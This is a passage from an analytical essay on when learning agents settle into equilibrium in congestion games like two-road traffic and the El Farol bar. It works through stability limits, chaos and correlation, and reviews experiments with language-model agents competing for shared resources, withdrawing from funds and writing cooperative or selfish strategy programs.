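x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))).

The number a combines how fast the drivers learn with how much is at stake, since journeys get longer as N grows. In the example b is 0.6. A learning rate of 3.9% gives a = 4, and one of 11.3% gives a = 12. If the cars start evenly divided, the share on the wide road develops as follows:

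| Day | Slower learners (a = 4) | Faster learners (a = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 60% | 31% |
| 4 | 60% | 94% |
| 5 | 60% | 21% |

The slower learners have settled. The faster ones end up alternating between about 24% and 96%.

### When the equilibrium becomes unstable

The rule is easier to follow in terms of log odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). Each day, the log odds fall by a(x − b). If x is a small distance d above b, they fall by ad, and near the equilibrium a change of one unit in the log odds changes the share by about b(1 − b). The new distance from equilibrium is therefore

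d × [1 − ab(1 − b)].

The distance shrinks if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which requires ab(1 − b) to be below 2. For b = 0.6, a must be below about 8.3. At a = 4 the bracket is 0.04, so nearly all of a small error disappears in a day. At a = 12 it is −1.88, so a small error almost doubles and changes sign.

*Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) proves that when *a* is below the limit, drivers who use this rule reach the equilibrium from any starting share except 0 and 1. An analyst who knows that *a* is below the limit can therefore rely on the equilibrium calculation.

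But the value of a depends on both the agent and the size of the group. Drivers with a learning rate of 3.9% settle only in groups of up to 208 cars, so a successful test with 100 cars would not show what 300 would do. If the city widened both roads in proportion to the traffic, however, each car would add less delay and a would stay the same. To predict whether a group will settle, an analyst needs the learning rate, the number of cars and the two delays. A test of one agent can measure the learning rate, but the other quantities are facts about the situation. Where this rule applies, the first and third views are therefore each partly right about what the prediction needs.

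A group test can also miss the instability if it is too short. At a = 8.5, just above the limit, a small deviation from equilibrium grows by only 4% a day. If 61% of the cars start on the wide road, the share is still within about 1.5 percentage points of equilibrium after ten days, but it eventually alternates between 49% and 71%.

### A correct average with long journeys

Chotibut and colleagues prove that the long-run average of x equals the equilibrium share b, whether or not the drivers settle. The log odds fall by a(x − b) each day, so their total change over T days is −a times the sum of the daily differences x − b. The log odds stay within fixed bounds because a crowded road always loses drivers, so this sum is also bounded. Dividing it by T gives the average difference between x and b, which therefore goes to zero as T grows.

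The faster learners' shares of 24% and 96% do average 60%. Their journeys, though, average 36.9 minutes instead of 24. The general formula is

average cost / lowest possible cost = 1 + (variance of x) / [b(1 − b)],

which gives 1.54 here. A correct forecast of average traffic therefore says nothing about the extra delay, which depends entirely on the swings.

Someone who studied the drivers one at a time could easily misjudge them. Both roads average 24 minutes over the long run, so a driver who always took the same road would save almost 13 minutes a day compared with the learners. A newcomer who each day took the road that was crowded the day before would average about six minutes. Others would then have a reason to copy the newcomer, and the theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes that everyone keeps using the same rule.

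Chotibut and colleagues examine when the price of anarchy is too optimistic. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. With very many drivers who each add little traffic, and road costs proportional to traffic, it is at most 4/3. For this pair of roads it is exactly 1, which suggests that selfish driving wastes nothing, but it is no longer a reliable guide once a passes the stability limit. With two identical roads and a = 20, more than 99% of drivers end up on the same road and all switch the next day. The average cost is then 1.97 times the minimum, and this ratio approaches 2 as a increases further. On two roads it can never exceed 2, because a share that averages b cannot have a variance above b(1 − b).

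The average share of traffic on each road is predictable only when delay rises with traffic in certain ways. Chotibut and colleagues also studied roads where delay rises with a higher power of the traffic. The long-run delays on the two roads still become equal, but the average share on each road can differ from the equilibrium share.

At Arthur's bar, the rule fixes a different quantity, the share of weeks that are overloaded. The payoffs from the four-person bar depend only on whether the bar is too full, not on how far over capacity it is. The log odds of going therefore rise by a fixed amount after a pleasant week and fall by the same amount after an overload. If that amount is 0.2 and 50 of 100 people come in the first week, attendance runs 50, 55, 60, 65, 60, 65 and so on. The rises and falls must balance in the long run, so half of all weeks are overloaded whatever the learning rate.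 Attendance never settles, but it doesn't swing between 0 and 100 either, because the log odds change by the same amount however big the crowd is.

### What chaos means here

When the two roads are identical, the least stable outcome under this rule is a regular alternation. Chotibut and colleagues prove that when the roads differ, the system becomes chaotic once a is large enough. With three or more roads, chaos appears as a increases, even if all the roads are identical.

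They use two standard definitions of chaos. In Li–Yorke chaos, there is an infinite set of starting points, too large to list one by one. The paths from any two of these points come arbitrarily close again and again but always separate. The second definition is based on the number of possible histories. Suppose an observer records each day only whether traffic was near equilibrium, too heavy on the wide road or too heavy on the narrow one. In a system that is chaotic in this sense, the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of days.

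For example, 875 cars with a learning rate of 3.9% give a = 35. The table compares two runs that differ only in the share of cars on the wide road at the start.

| Days after the start | Starting at 50% | Starting at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 96% |
| 6 | 86% | 85% |
| 9 | 43% | 49% |
| 13 | 24% | 8% |
| 15 | 7% | 85% |

Bielawski and colleagues give the mirror image of this game, with b = 0.4, as an example of chaos. Neither run involves any randomness, yet an analyst who knew the rule exactly but measured the starting share only to the nearest two percentage points could not predict which road would be jammed two weeks later.

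The averages remain easy to predict. Over the first 16 days they are 57% and 61%, and the bounds on the log odds guarantee that after 100 days both are within one percentage point of 60%. Anyone who knows a and b can also calculate limits that the share will eventually stay within. For the faster learners in the original group of 100, these are about 20% and 98%. At a = 35, the limits are too close to 0% and 100% to be useful.

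Many runs of a system can settle into a simple pattern even when the system is provably chaotic. A repeating cycle of three values is enough to prove Li–Yorke chaos, and for some values of a and b such a cycle attracts nearby paths, so many runs can end in a three-day pattern. Chotibut and colleagues also found games with two attracting cycles that have different average delays, so the long-run delay depends on where the drivers start.

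### Can slower learning solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to let the learning rate shrink over time. A single agent that applies the multiplicative weights rule to any record of costs then has a mathematical guarantee. It concerns regret, the extra cost an agent has paid compared with the best single option in hindsight. For two options and T days, with ε = 1/√T, the average regret per day is at most

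(M + 1)√(ln 2 / T),

where M is the highest possible cost. This looks like the kind of single-agent result that could replace group tests, but M grows with the crowd. If 1,000 cars use the two roads, the worst journey takes 600 minutes and the equilibrium journey 240. Bringing the guaranteed regret down to 1% of an equilibrium journey takes about 43,000 days.

The group may settle sooner than the guarantee requires. If the learning rate is 1/√n on day n, the value of a for 1,000 cars falls below the stability limit after about 14,500 days, or almost 40 years. Chotibut and colleagues argue that such waits make the remedy worthless for commuters, and that if traffic grows in proportion to √n, the system can stay chaotic forever. The objection about waiting is weaker for software agents, because 14,500 rounds take about four hours if they choose once a second.

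Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. The multiplicative weights rule and a variant of it failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choices.

Differences between agents can also help a group settle. Suppose half of the 100 drivers are slower learners and half are faster ones, and all start at 50%. The share on the wide road then goes 50%, 68%, 53%, 66%, 55%, 64%, with shrinking swings around 60%. The faster learners would never settle in self-play, but they settle in this mixed group because its average learning speed is low enough. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports a related result for repeated games in which players can reward cooperation. Variation in learning rates was enough to produce stable and nearly optimal cooperation among entirely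 selfish learners, because it preserved the variety of strategies they started with.

Mixing agents that learn at different speeds does not make their behaviour settle if they all learn too fast. Chotibut and colleagues mixed two equal groups, one with a = 20 and the other with a = 30, with an equilibrium share of 0.8. The shares kept moving in a complicated pattern, but the average across both groups still equalled the equilibrium.

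### Other rules and forgetful agents

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of learning rules called Follow the Regularized Leader. An agent using one of these rules chooses the probabilities that would have minimised its past costs plus a penalty, which keeps it from reacting too strongly to a few observations. The rules differ in their penalty. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) prove in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* that, for a large class of penalties, traffic on two unequal roads becomes chaotic when enough cars use them, but its average over time still equals the equilibrium value.

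They also found a danger that plain multiplicative weights does not have. With one penalty and an equilibrium share of 0.61, the equilibrium was stable, but the same drivers reached it from one starting point and ended up in chaos from another. So even if a tester nudges a group slightly away from equilibrium and sees it return, the group could still behave chaotically after a larger shock.

So far, agents have given a journey from last year the same weight as yesterday's. Bielawski and colleagues added forgetting by multiplying the old log odds by 1 − σ before each update, where σ runs from 0 (perfect memory) to 1 (only the last round counts). The summary of their result, that memory loss can prevent chaos, is easy to misread as a claim that forgetful agents settle more readily. In fact they become unstable sooner. For b = 0.6, their equations give:

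| Memory loss σ | Settles while a is below | Behaviour when a is very large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | chaos |
| 0.25 | 7.2 | chaos |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | alternates between two values |
| 1 | 4.0 | alternates between two values |

At a = 7, agents with a perfect memory settle, but agents with σ = 0.5 do not. Forgetting helps only at larger values of a, where it can replace chaos with a regular alternation. For very large a, it does so when b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), and chaos remains outside that range.

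Forgetting can also move the average away from the equilibrium. If drivers remember only the previous day and a is 12, nearly all of them take the wide road one day and nearly all take the narrow road the next. The average share is about 50%, instead of the equilibrium share of 60%. So even a forecast of average traffic requires knowing something about the drivers' memory.

The drivers' memory also affects what a road operator can do. Drivers with a perfect memory and a = 12 would settle if the operator changed the roads so that at least 79% of cars used the wide one at equilibrium. If drivers forget anything, no change to the roads makes the equilibrium stable once a is large enough. The operator would then have to slow the drivers' reactions or get them to reconsider on different days. If a random half of them reconsider each day, small errors shrink for values of a up to twice the usual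 limit.

Bielawski and colleagues point out that people in experiments often react strongly to differences in payoff and reliably show some forgetting. The measured strength of these reactions depends on the units of payoff, so we cannot compare it directly with the limits in the table. But these findings are evidence against assuming that real learners take the tiny steps that the proofs of convergence need.

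### Games with many players

Congestion games are among the games in which learning is most likely to settle, because they have a potential function. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied learning in games without one, using payoffs that were drawn at random and then held fixed. Some groups of players reached a single stable point, others had several stable points, and others cycled or became chaotic.

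For games in which each player has very many possible actions, the calculated range of learning parameters for which play converges shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity. This suggests that chaos may be normal in complicated games with many players.

Random payoffs make the result general but limit what we can conclude from it about any particular system. Real markets and networks have a structure that designers can choose, which random games mostly lack. Learning also still converges within some range when the number of players is finite. Even so, given this result, an analyst who wants to use an equilibrium to predict the behavior of a large, complicated group needs a specific reason to believe that the group will reach it.

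### Do language-model agents learn like this?

A language-model agent usually keeps the same weights while in use and adapts by reading about past results, so it does not literally apply any of these rules, but it could still behave as if it did. The curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to language models' opinions has the same shape as the rule for agents that remember only the last round. The two formulas match if x is the share of agents holding an opinion and a = −4β. The minus sign appears because their agents joined the majority, whereas drivers avoid it.

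At β = 2, the agents respond as steeply as drivers with a = 8, which is twice the limit for two identical roads when drivers remember only the previous day. The same models might not alternately fill and empty a road, though, because they may react very differently to traffic figures than to opinions, and De Marzo and colleagues' agents responded one at a time.

A tester also cannot treat *a* as a fixed property of a model. Instructions changed how Yao and colleagues' agents bid in the Kelly game, and the description of past rounds changed how Goodyear and colleagues' agents chose routes, so the equation would have to account for the wording of the prompt.

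To check whether the equation fits a particular agent and prompt, a tester could show the agent invented travel times, ask it many times which road it would take, and vary the gap between the roads' times. Under multiplicative weights, each extra minute in the gap shifts the log odds of the agent's choice by the same amount, which gives the learning rate. To measure forgetting, the tester could move the same delay further back in the record. The shift should stay the same if σ is 0 and shrink with the delay's age otherwise. From those two measurements and the facts about the roads, the tester could calculate the largest group that should settle, then test the prediction by running one group below that size and one above it.

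## Whether language-model agents make the same forecast at the same time

The road equations assume that drivers choose at random, independently of one another, so in a very large crowd the share of cars on the wide road equals each driver's probability of taking it. Language-model agents may be less independent. If many of them run on the same model and read the same traffic report, they may all expect the wide road to be clear and crowd onto it together, even if each takes it 60% of the time over a month.

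### How correlation turns into swings

The variance of attendance A, as in the bar problem, is the sum of the agents' own variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of agents. If each of N agents goes with probability p, each variance is p(1 − p). If any two agents' choices have correlation r, each of the N(N − 1) covariances is r × p(1 − p), so

Var(A) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

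The table gives the standard deviation of attendance for a small group and a large one.

| Correlation r | 4 agents, p = 0.5 | 100 agents, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 34.8 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 49.0 |

A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice among four agents, but among 100 it more than triples the standard deviation of attendance. A bar with 60 places would overflow only slightly more often than if guests chose independently, but when it did, the excess would typically be about 13 people instead of four. A very small negative correlation can keep attendance constant, as it would if a rota sent a different random 60 people each week (r = −1/99).

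### What copies of one model can reveal

An agent's record of going 60% of the time gives p but not r. Suppose one agent goes with probability 0.6 every week, and another goes with probability 0.9 after a quiet week and 0.3 after a busy one. If quiet and busy weeks are equally common, both go 60% of the time. With a hundred copies of the first agent, weekly attendance has a standard deviation of 4.9. With a hundred copies of the second, attendance alternates between about 90 and 30, so the standard deviation is about 30.

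A tester can detect this difference by giving two copies the same histories and counting how often they disagree. For two agents that each go with probability p,

share of disagreements = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

Two independent agents with p = 0.6 make different forecasts 48% of the time. Two copies of the second agent do so 18% of the time after quiet weeks and 42% after busy ones, or 30% on average. The correlation between their forecasts is therefore r = 1 − 0.30/0.48 = 0.375.

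This estimate covers only the correlation that comes from reading the same history, and only for the histories the tester chose. It leaves out correlation caused by messages between agents or by events that affect all copies at once, such as a model update. It also doesn't measure correlation between different developers' agents.

The correlation can also change greatly with the prompt. In the two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, a warning that other drivers would see the same daily tip lengthened the average journey of 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini from 64 to 95 minutes (the minimum was 60). If each road carried half the traffic in the long run, as seems likely, the warning raised the variance of the traffic from about 5 times to about 44 times that of independent drivers. Setting these ratios equal to 1 + 49r gives correlations of about 0.08 without the warning and 0.87 with it. For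 the groups of 20 people who got the tip and the warning, the same calculation gives a correlation of about zero.

### Overload without much correlation

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found that language-model agents overloaded a shared resource, and they attribute this to correlated reasoning. Johnson cites this earlier paper in his study of small models. Mori and Johnson did 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two places. They gave each agent the capacity, the number of players, its own results, and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. They told the agents to win as often as possible but did not tell them that the other players were language models. As in the four-person bar, a right choice earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.

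Each agent also had one of six personalities: neutral, risk-averse, contrarian, trend-following, optimistic or pessimistic. In some runs, a program reversed 15% of the agents' decisions at random to make them less predictable.

The main comparison uses four agents and two places. The last column gives the probability of each agent requesting the resource that would produce the same overload rate if the four agents acted independently.

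| Agents | Rounds with an overload | Equivalent request probability |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.5% | 0.74 |
| Smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku) | 53.8% | 0.64 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 56.8% | 0.65 |
| Capacity-matching baseline | 31.25% | 0.50 |

Correlation alone cannot explain the larger models' result. Overloading two places takes at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5% of rounds require average demand of at least 3 × 0.725 = 2.175. If average demand had equalled the capacity of two, the overload rate could not have exceeded two thirds, however correlated the requests were. The larger models' average demand must therefore have exceeded capacity, and if it was high enough, it could explain the overloads without any correlation.

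The runs in which all agents had the same personality point the same way. These runs used three agents, one place and the larger models. Mori and Johnson measured how similarly the agents acted with a diversity score,

S = N² / (sum of the squared correlations over all ordered pairs, counting each agent with itself),

which is 3 when three agents are uncorrelated and 1 when they always move together.

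| All three agents | Rounds with an overload | Average demand must be at least | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% | 0.50 | 2.95 |
| Contrarian | 70% | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Trend-following | 81% | 1.62 | 2.95 |
| Optimistic | 89% | 1.78 | 2.98 |
| Tossing coins | 50% | 1.00 | 2.80 |

Every group of language models had a higher diversity score than the coin-tossers, who were independent by design and whose score differed from 3 only by chance. The optimists' score corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.06, positive or negative. However, the score treats an agent that goes every time as uncorrelated with the others. Mori and Johnson warn that a high score can hide nearly identical behaviour when all the agents request the resource in almost every round.

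These agents seem to have shared a habit more than a forecast that changed for all of them at once. A single-agent test can detect a habit of asking too often. For example, a tester could give one optimistic agent the attendance record of a bar that is usually too full and see whether it still goes. The same test would be much less informative about a group whose members each went at the right average rate but on the same nights.

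### Did smarter agents do worse?

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents increased the failure rate. They acknowledge that the runs varied the number of agents, capacity, model size, personalities and randomisation method at the same time, so other differences may account for part of the gap. They give no margins of error for the two overload rates.

Differences in personality could easily have produced the 18.7-point gap between larger and smaller models. In the three-agent runs, changing every agent from risk-averse to optimistic raised the overload rate by 64 percentage points. If the share of optimistic groups were 30 percentage points higher in one set of such runs than in another, and the share of risk-averse groups 30 points lower, the average overload rate would be about 19 points higher.

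The baseline, in which each agent requests with probability C/N, also makes both sets of models look worse. Agents told to win as often as possible have no reason to request at that rate. In the symmetric equilibrium of the four-agent game, such agents overload the resource in 56.8% of rounds, slightly more often than the smaller models did. The larger models still exceeded that figure by about 16 percentage points.

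With three agents and one place, going is right only if neither of the others goes, which has probability (1 − p)², and staying away is right only if both others go, which has probability p². These probabilities are equal at p = 1/2, so the coin-tossers in the table are playing the symmetric equilibrium, with an overload rate of 50%. Mori and Johnson show that p = 1/2 also maximizes the average number of right choices by independent agents, at 0.75 per round compared with 0.67 under the capacity-matching baseline. They defend their baseline as a safety standard, which is reasonable for an electricity grid, but they did not ask the agents to pursue safety.

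The 72.5% figure also conflicts with another passage in the paper. For each agent, Mori and Johnson calculated the share of rounds in which it requested the resource and an overload occurred. At an overload rate of 72.5%, with at least three of the four agents requesting in each overloaded round, this share must average at least 3 × 0.725 / 4 = 0.54. Yet they report that 19 of the 20 agents in Phase 5, their large-model experiments with four agents, belong to a cluster of 42 agents whose average share is 0.206. Four agents with that average share could have overloaded the resource in at most 27.5% of rounds, which is below the baseline.

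The 19 also could not just be unusual members of the cluster, because the shares of all 42 members add up to only about 8.7. The shares of twenty agents from runs with 72.5% overload would total at least 10.9. Even if the twentieth agent's share were the maximum of 1, the other 19 would total at least 9.9, which is more than the whole cluster's total. So either the 72.5% comes from other runs or one of the figures is wrong. Mori and Johnson do not say which runs produced the 72.5%. They also do not give the capacity in Phase 5, though two is the only capacity they report for groups of four. If Phase 5 was a separate set of runs, its larger models overloaded the resource in at most 64% of rounds, and probably far fewer.

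Mori and Johnson also call these clusters tribes. They sorted 154 agents from all the runs by measures such as how often each requested the resource, using a method that always returns the number of clusters the researcher asks for. They asked for three. Most agents in a cluster never met, so the clusters are types of behaviour rather than alliances. In the largest, with 48% of the agents, the average agent made a request in 84.5% of rounds. This is close to the 85% expected of an agent that always decides to request the resource but has 15% of its decisions reversed.

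Personality predicted the clusters fairly well. About 73% of the optimists and 74% of the trend-followers ended up in this heavy-demand cluster, while 58% of the risk-averse agents ended up in a cluster that requested the resource only 20% of the time. The longest stretch without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds for agents in that low-demand cluster, so an operator who looked only at overloads would miss their failure to get it.

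The models are also old. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025. The experiment is good evidence that some prompts make small groups of models like these demand far too much, but it is weak evidence that capability caused the overloads, and even weaker for current models.

### Agents that walk and talk

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed language models in a version of the bar problem where they could talk to one another. Twenty GPT-4o agents moved around a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the middle. In each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, send a short message to agents within five squares, and write a note to itself for the next step. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside. In all ten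 runs, attendance rose and then settled slightly above 12.

Attendance looks much steadier than in other bar experiments, but the rules make sudden swings almost impossible. An agent far from the bar needs many steps to reach it, and those already inside stay there unless they choose to leave. In Arthur's version, everybody starts each week at home, so the bar can go from empty to full at once. The steady attendance therefore does not show that the agents' forecasts were independent, or that they made forecasts at all.

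The prompt also set no goal. It described the bar and, for agents inside only, indicated whether it was comfortable, but it assigned no points for being there or staying away. Takata and colleagues interpret attendance just above the threshold as settling for a good enough result, as people do. Without a payoff, though, we cannot tell whether an agent that stayed in a crowded bar misjudged the crowd or liked the company. By the usual scoring, the bar would have counted as overcrowded most of the time once attendance settled, even though average attendance was close to the threshold.

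Messages can make agents act together or help them spread out. Some agents invited others to join them on the way to the bar, and in all ten runs agents gathered into a group before the bar became crowded. One agent left a crowded bar, saying it was making room for others. A test in which agents see only past attendance would not reveal either effect.

Takata and colleagues also argue that the agents responded sensibly to crowding. When the bar was crowded, the share of agents inside that stayed put fell from 76.5% to 42.4%, which fits this argument. The share of agents outside that stayed put rose from 39.0% to 81.2%, which Takata and colleagues interpret as waiting. But agents outside received no report on the crowding and could not exchange messages with those inside. Some may have remembered a crowd or heard about it from an agent that had just left. Others may have preferred to stay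 outside and still been there late in the run, when the bar was full.

### When a shared forecast comes true

Making the same forecast as others hurts people deciding whether to go to a bar, but it helps investors in a run on a fund. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. When investors leave, the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay them, and those who stay bear that loss. The more investors an agent expects to leave, the more reason it has to leave too.

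In the June 2025 draft, Anand and colleagues used a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could choose to leave early and receive 1 unit each. If n investors leave, each of those who stay can expect

[50 − n(1 + λ)] / (50 − n) × 2θ,

where θ measures the health of the economy from 0 to 1 and λ is the extra cost of selling assets early. Take θ = 0.6 and λ = 0.25. An investor who stays can expect 1.2 if nobody leaves, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 leave. Everybody staying is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everybody leaving. At this λ, both equilibria exist when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range leaving is always better, and above it staying is always better.

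In the later working paper, Anand and colleagues report that the language models acted alike at both extremes. In between, where theory allows both outcomes, agents with identical prompts formed different beliefs about one another, so some left and others stayed. This is direct evidence that copies of one model can make different forecasts from the same information. The evidence for the beliefs is less direct, because another language model inferred them from the agents' written reasoning, which may not show what caused the decision.

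*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement to the prompt, which gave the agents no basis for choosing between the two equilibria. When each agent instead received its own slightly inaccurate figure for the health of the economy, their beliefs became more alike and they tended to take the same action. Economic theory predicts that investors in this version of the game will leave if their figure is below a single cutoff, and the models' decisions followed that prediction closely.

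Anand and colleagues regard the disagreement as a source of instability because it makes outcomes harder to predict. Its effect on the number of agents who leave depends on whether they disagree independently. If each of the 30 agents independently leaves with probability one half, the number leaving averages 15, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If they all share one belief, which is equally likely to make them all leave or all stay, the average is still 15 but the standard deviation is 15. Independent disagreement would be an advantage for a shared server or road because the load would vary less.

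How much agents disagree also depends on the model and the stakes. In the June draft, when λ was 0.05, copies of OpenAI's o3-mini switched almost in unison from leaving to staying at θ of about 0.51. But at that λ, two equilibria exist only for θ between 0.50 and 0.54, so there was little room for disagreement. At λ = 0.35, the range extends to about 0.97. Withdrawals then fell gradually and noisily as θ rose, and in some cases 40 to 50% of the investors left.

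In the same draft, a single-agent test does predict the group's failure. Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a method by which an algorithm learns the value of each action by trial and error. When the fund held bonds that could default, groups of these algorithms withdrew their money even when staying had the higher expected return. A single algorithm with no co-players behaved in much the same way. After losses from a few defaults, it stayed less often and so had fewer chances to learn that staying usually paid.

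### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have published a repetition of Mori and Johnson's experiment with models from mid-2026 or later. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran a larger bar game, but with ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. In each of 20 rounds, agents that went to the bar received 10 if at most six went and −2 if more did, and agents that stayed home received 1. Every agent saw its own history and the previous round's attendance, and Ilami and Heydari varied how many other agents' past choices each one could see.

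The group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less, averaged 192 when agents saw no one else's choices and 125 when they saw everyone's. Ten agents that always stayed at home would have earned 128. Ten that each went independently with probability 0.6, which matches expected attendance to capacity, would have earned about 375, about twice the better of the two results.

Across the runs, agents tended to move away from the choices they saw other agents make. That is sensible for one agent, but when all ten see the same choices, they may all move away together. More links make the agents' inputs more alike, and copies of one model should be most correlated when their inputs are similar. Adding a few links improved the result, but adding more made it worse.

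Ilami and Heydari chose the bar's capacity and the prompt's wording after trial runs because they wanted a game where information could matter. In the final prompt, they tell agents that going is usually the better choice, and attendance then swings up and down. They report that with other settings, the agents herded toward staying home. Agents using the same model can therefore overcrowd the bar or leave it underused, depending on how the tester describes it. Instructions also affected demand in the Kelly game, where Yao and colleagues' agents asked for less when encouraged to cooperate over many rounds.

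*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests two models from mid-2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 smaller open models. In its test closest to the bar problem, two copies of a model each choose an action once, without communicating, and do well only if their choices differ. Each copy is told that the other runs on the same model. On a scale where 1 is the best joint result, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 the worst possible result, several open models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to pick the same action. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored close to 1.

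This counts against a general rule that more capable models coordinate worse. Among the open models, size made no consistent difference. But reasoning well about an identical copy cannot by itself explain the newer models' success. Two copies with identical inputs choose from the same probabilities, so they differ at most half the time with two actions and at most 90% of the time with ten. To differ almost always, they must read different inputs. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts showed these roles, a model could use them to decide which copy takes which action.

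To save money, Sinishaw and colleagues left the two newer models out of the team games, so those models were not tested in larger groups. In one of those games, four to six agents compete for a congested resource. Most of the open models did worse than the equilibrium in that game when they had two actions to choose from.

The server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues is a better guide to what recent models do without roles. In it, copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 all crowded onto the larger server. A tester could repeat the experiment after giving each of the nine agents its own number. If the copies then split between the servers, the earlier crowding would have been caused by their identical inputs, not by an inability to work out that the others would reason the same way.

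## Whether results from small games hold for large populations and deployed agents

The server experiment used nine agents, and many other experiments with language models used six or fewer. A cloud provider may serve thousands of agents, and those agents will be doing work for someone instead of playing a game with stated payoffs. A forecast based on a small game is useful to the provider only if it still holds at that scale and for that kind of work.

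### Programs that can play in groups of hundreds

The agents in the games by Willis and colleagues are programs, so they can play in groups of hundreds without querying a language model in every round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the programs by describing each strategy in plain English and then turning the description into code. The selfish and public-spirited instructions were each worded four ways, with terms such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", so that the result would not depend on a single word. Each model wrote 512 programs for each instruction in each game, or 9,216 in all.

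The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. The table shows the welfare of a group of 64 players if everyone always cooperates and if no one ever does, calculated from the payoffs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

| Game | What a cooperator does | Everyone cooperates | Nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | gives up 1 unit, which becomes 2 units split among all players | 100% | 0% |
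| Collective risk | gives up 1 unit; all players receive 2 if at least half do this | 75% | 24% |
| Common resource | takes half as much of the stock as a defector takes | 95% | 0% |

In the resource game, if a share c of the players hold back, c/2 of the stock remains after the harvest. The remainder can at most triple before the next round, so the stock changes by a factor of at most 3c/2. It therefore shrinks towards zero if fewer than two thirds of the players keep holding back. This threshold is the same for four players as for 256, so the game's rules alone do not make large groups fail.

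### From four players to 256

Willis and colleagues tested programs written by the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They varied the share of selfish programs and drew 200 random groups for each mixture. In the resource game, Gemini's programs did well in every mixture of four, even when all four were selfish. But in groups of 64, they reached only 50% welfare when every program came from a public-spirited prompt. Claude's and GPT's public-spirited programs did well together at every size. A tester who tested only groups of four might have chosen Gemini, the worst of the three models for a large public-spirited group.

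The other games gave different rankings. In the public goods game, welfare stayed fairly high for Gemini even in all-selfish groups, but collapsed for Claude and GPT once the public-spirited share fell to about 40%. In the collective risk game, groups of Claude's programs did well with the smallest public-spirited share, about 40%, compared with 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini. When most programs were selfish, results in that game worsened faster in larger groups.

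Incentives explain part of the effect of group size. A player who contributes 1 unit in the public goods game gets 2/n back, which is 0.5 units with four players but only about 0.03 with 64. A model asked for a selfish strategy can derive this from the rules.

The programs may also respond differently when the number of players changes. In the public goods game, a typical public-spirited program written by Gemini keeps contributing if the number of other players who contributed is at least half the group size. In a group of four, that means two of the other three. An observer who saw only groups of four could not tell whether the program required two contributors, two thirds of the other players or half the group size. In a group of 64, those rules would require 2, 42 and 32 contributors, respectively.

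### How far the fingerprints predicted the group results

Willis and colleagues call a program's responses to the 5,461 possible seven-round histories its behavioural fingerprint. The table shows the average share of those histories after which the programs cooperated.

| Model and instruction | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, public-spirited | 68% | 79% | 51% |
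| Gemini, public-spirited | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| GPT, public-spirited | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| Claude, selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini, selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT, selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

These averages would have been a poor basis for a forecast. In the resource game, Gemini's programs had the lowest cooperation rates under both instructions, but they did best in groups of four.

This is partly because the seventh and last round makes up 75% of the average, since 4,096 of the 5,461 histories lead up to it. A program that holds back until the last round and then takes as much as it can would score only 25%. But when every player does this in the resource game, the group gets the best possible result, because the stock has no use after the last round. Willis and colleagues report that Gemini's public-spirited programs often defected at the end of this game, so part of their low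 score reflects good play.

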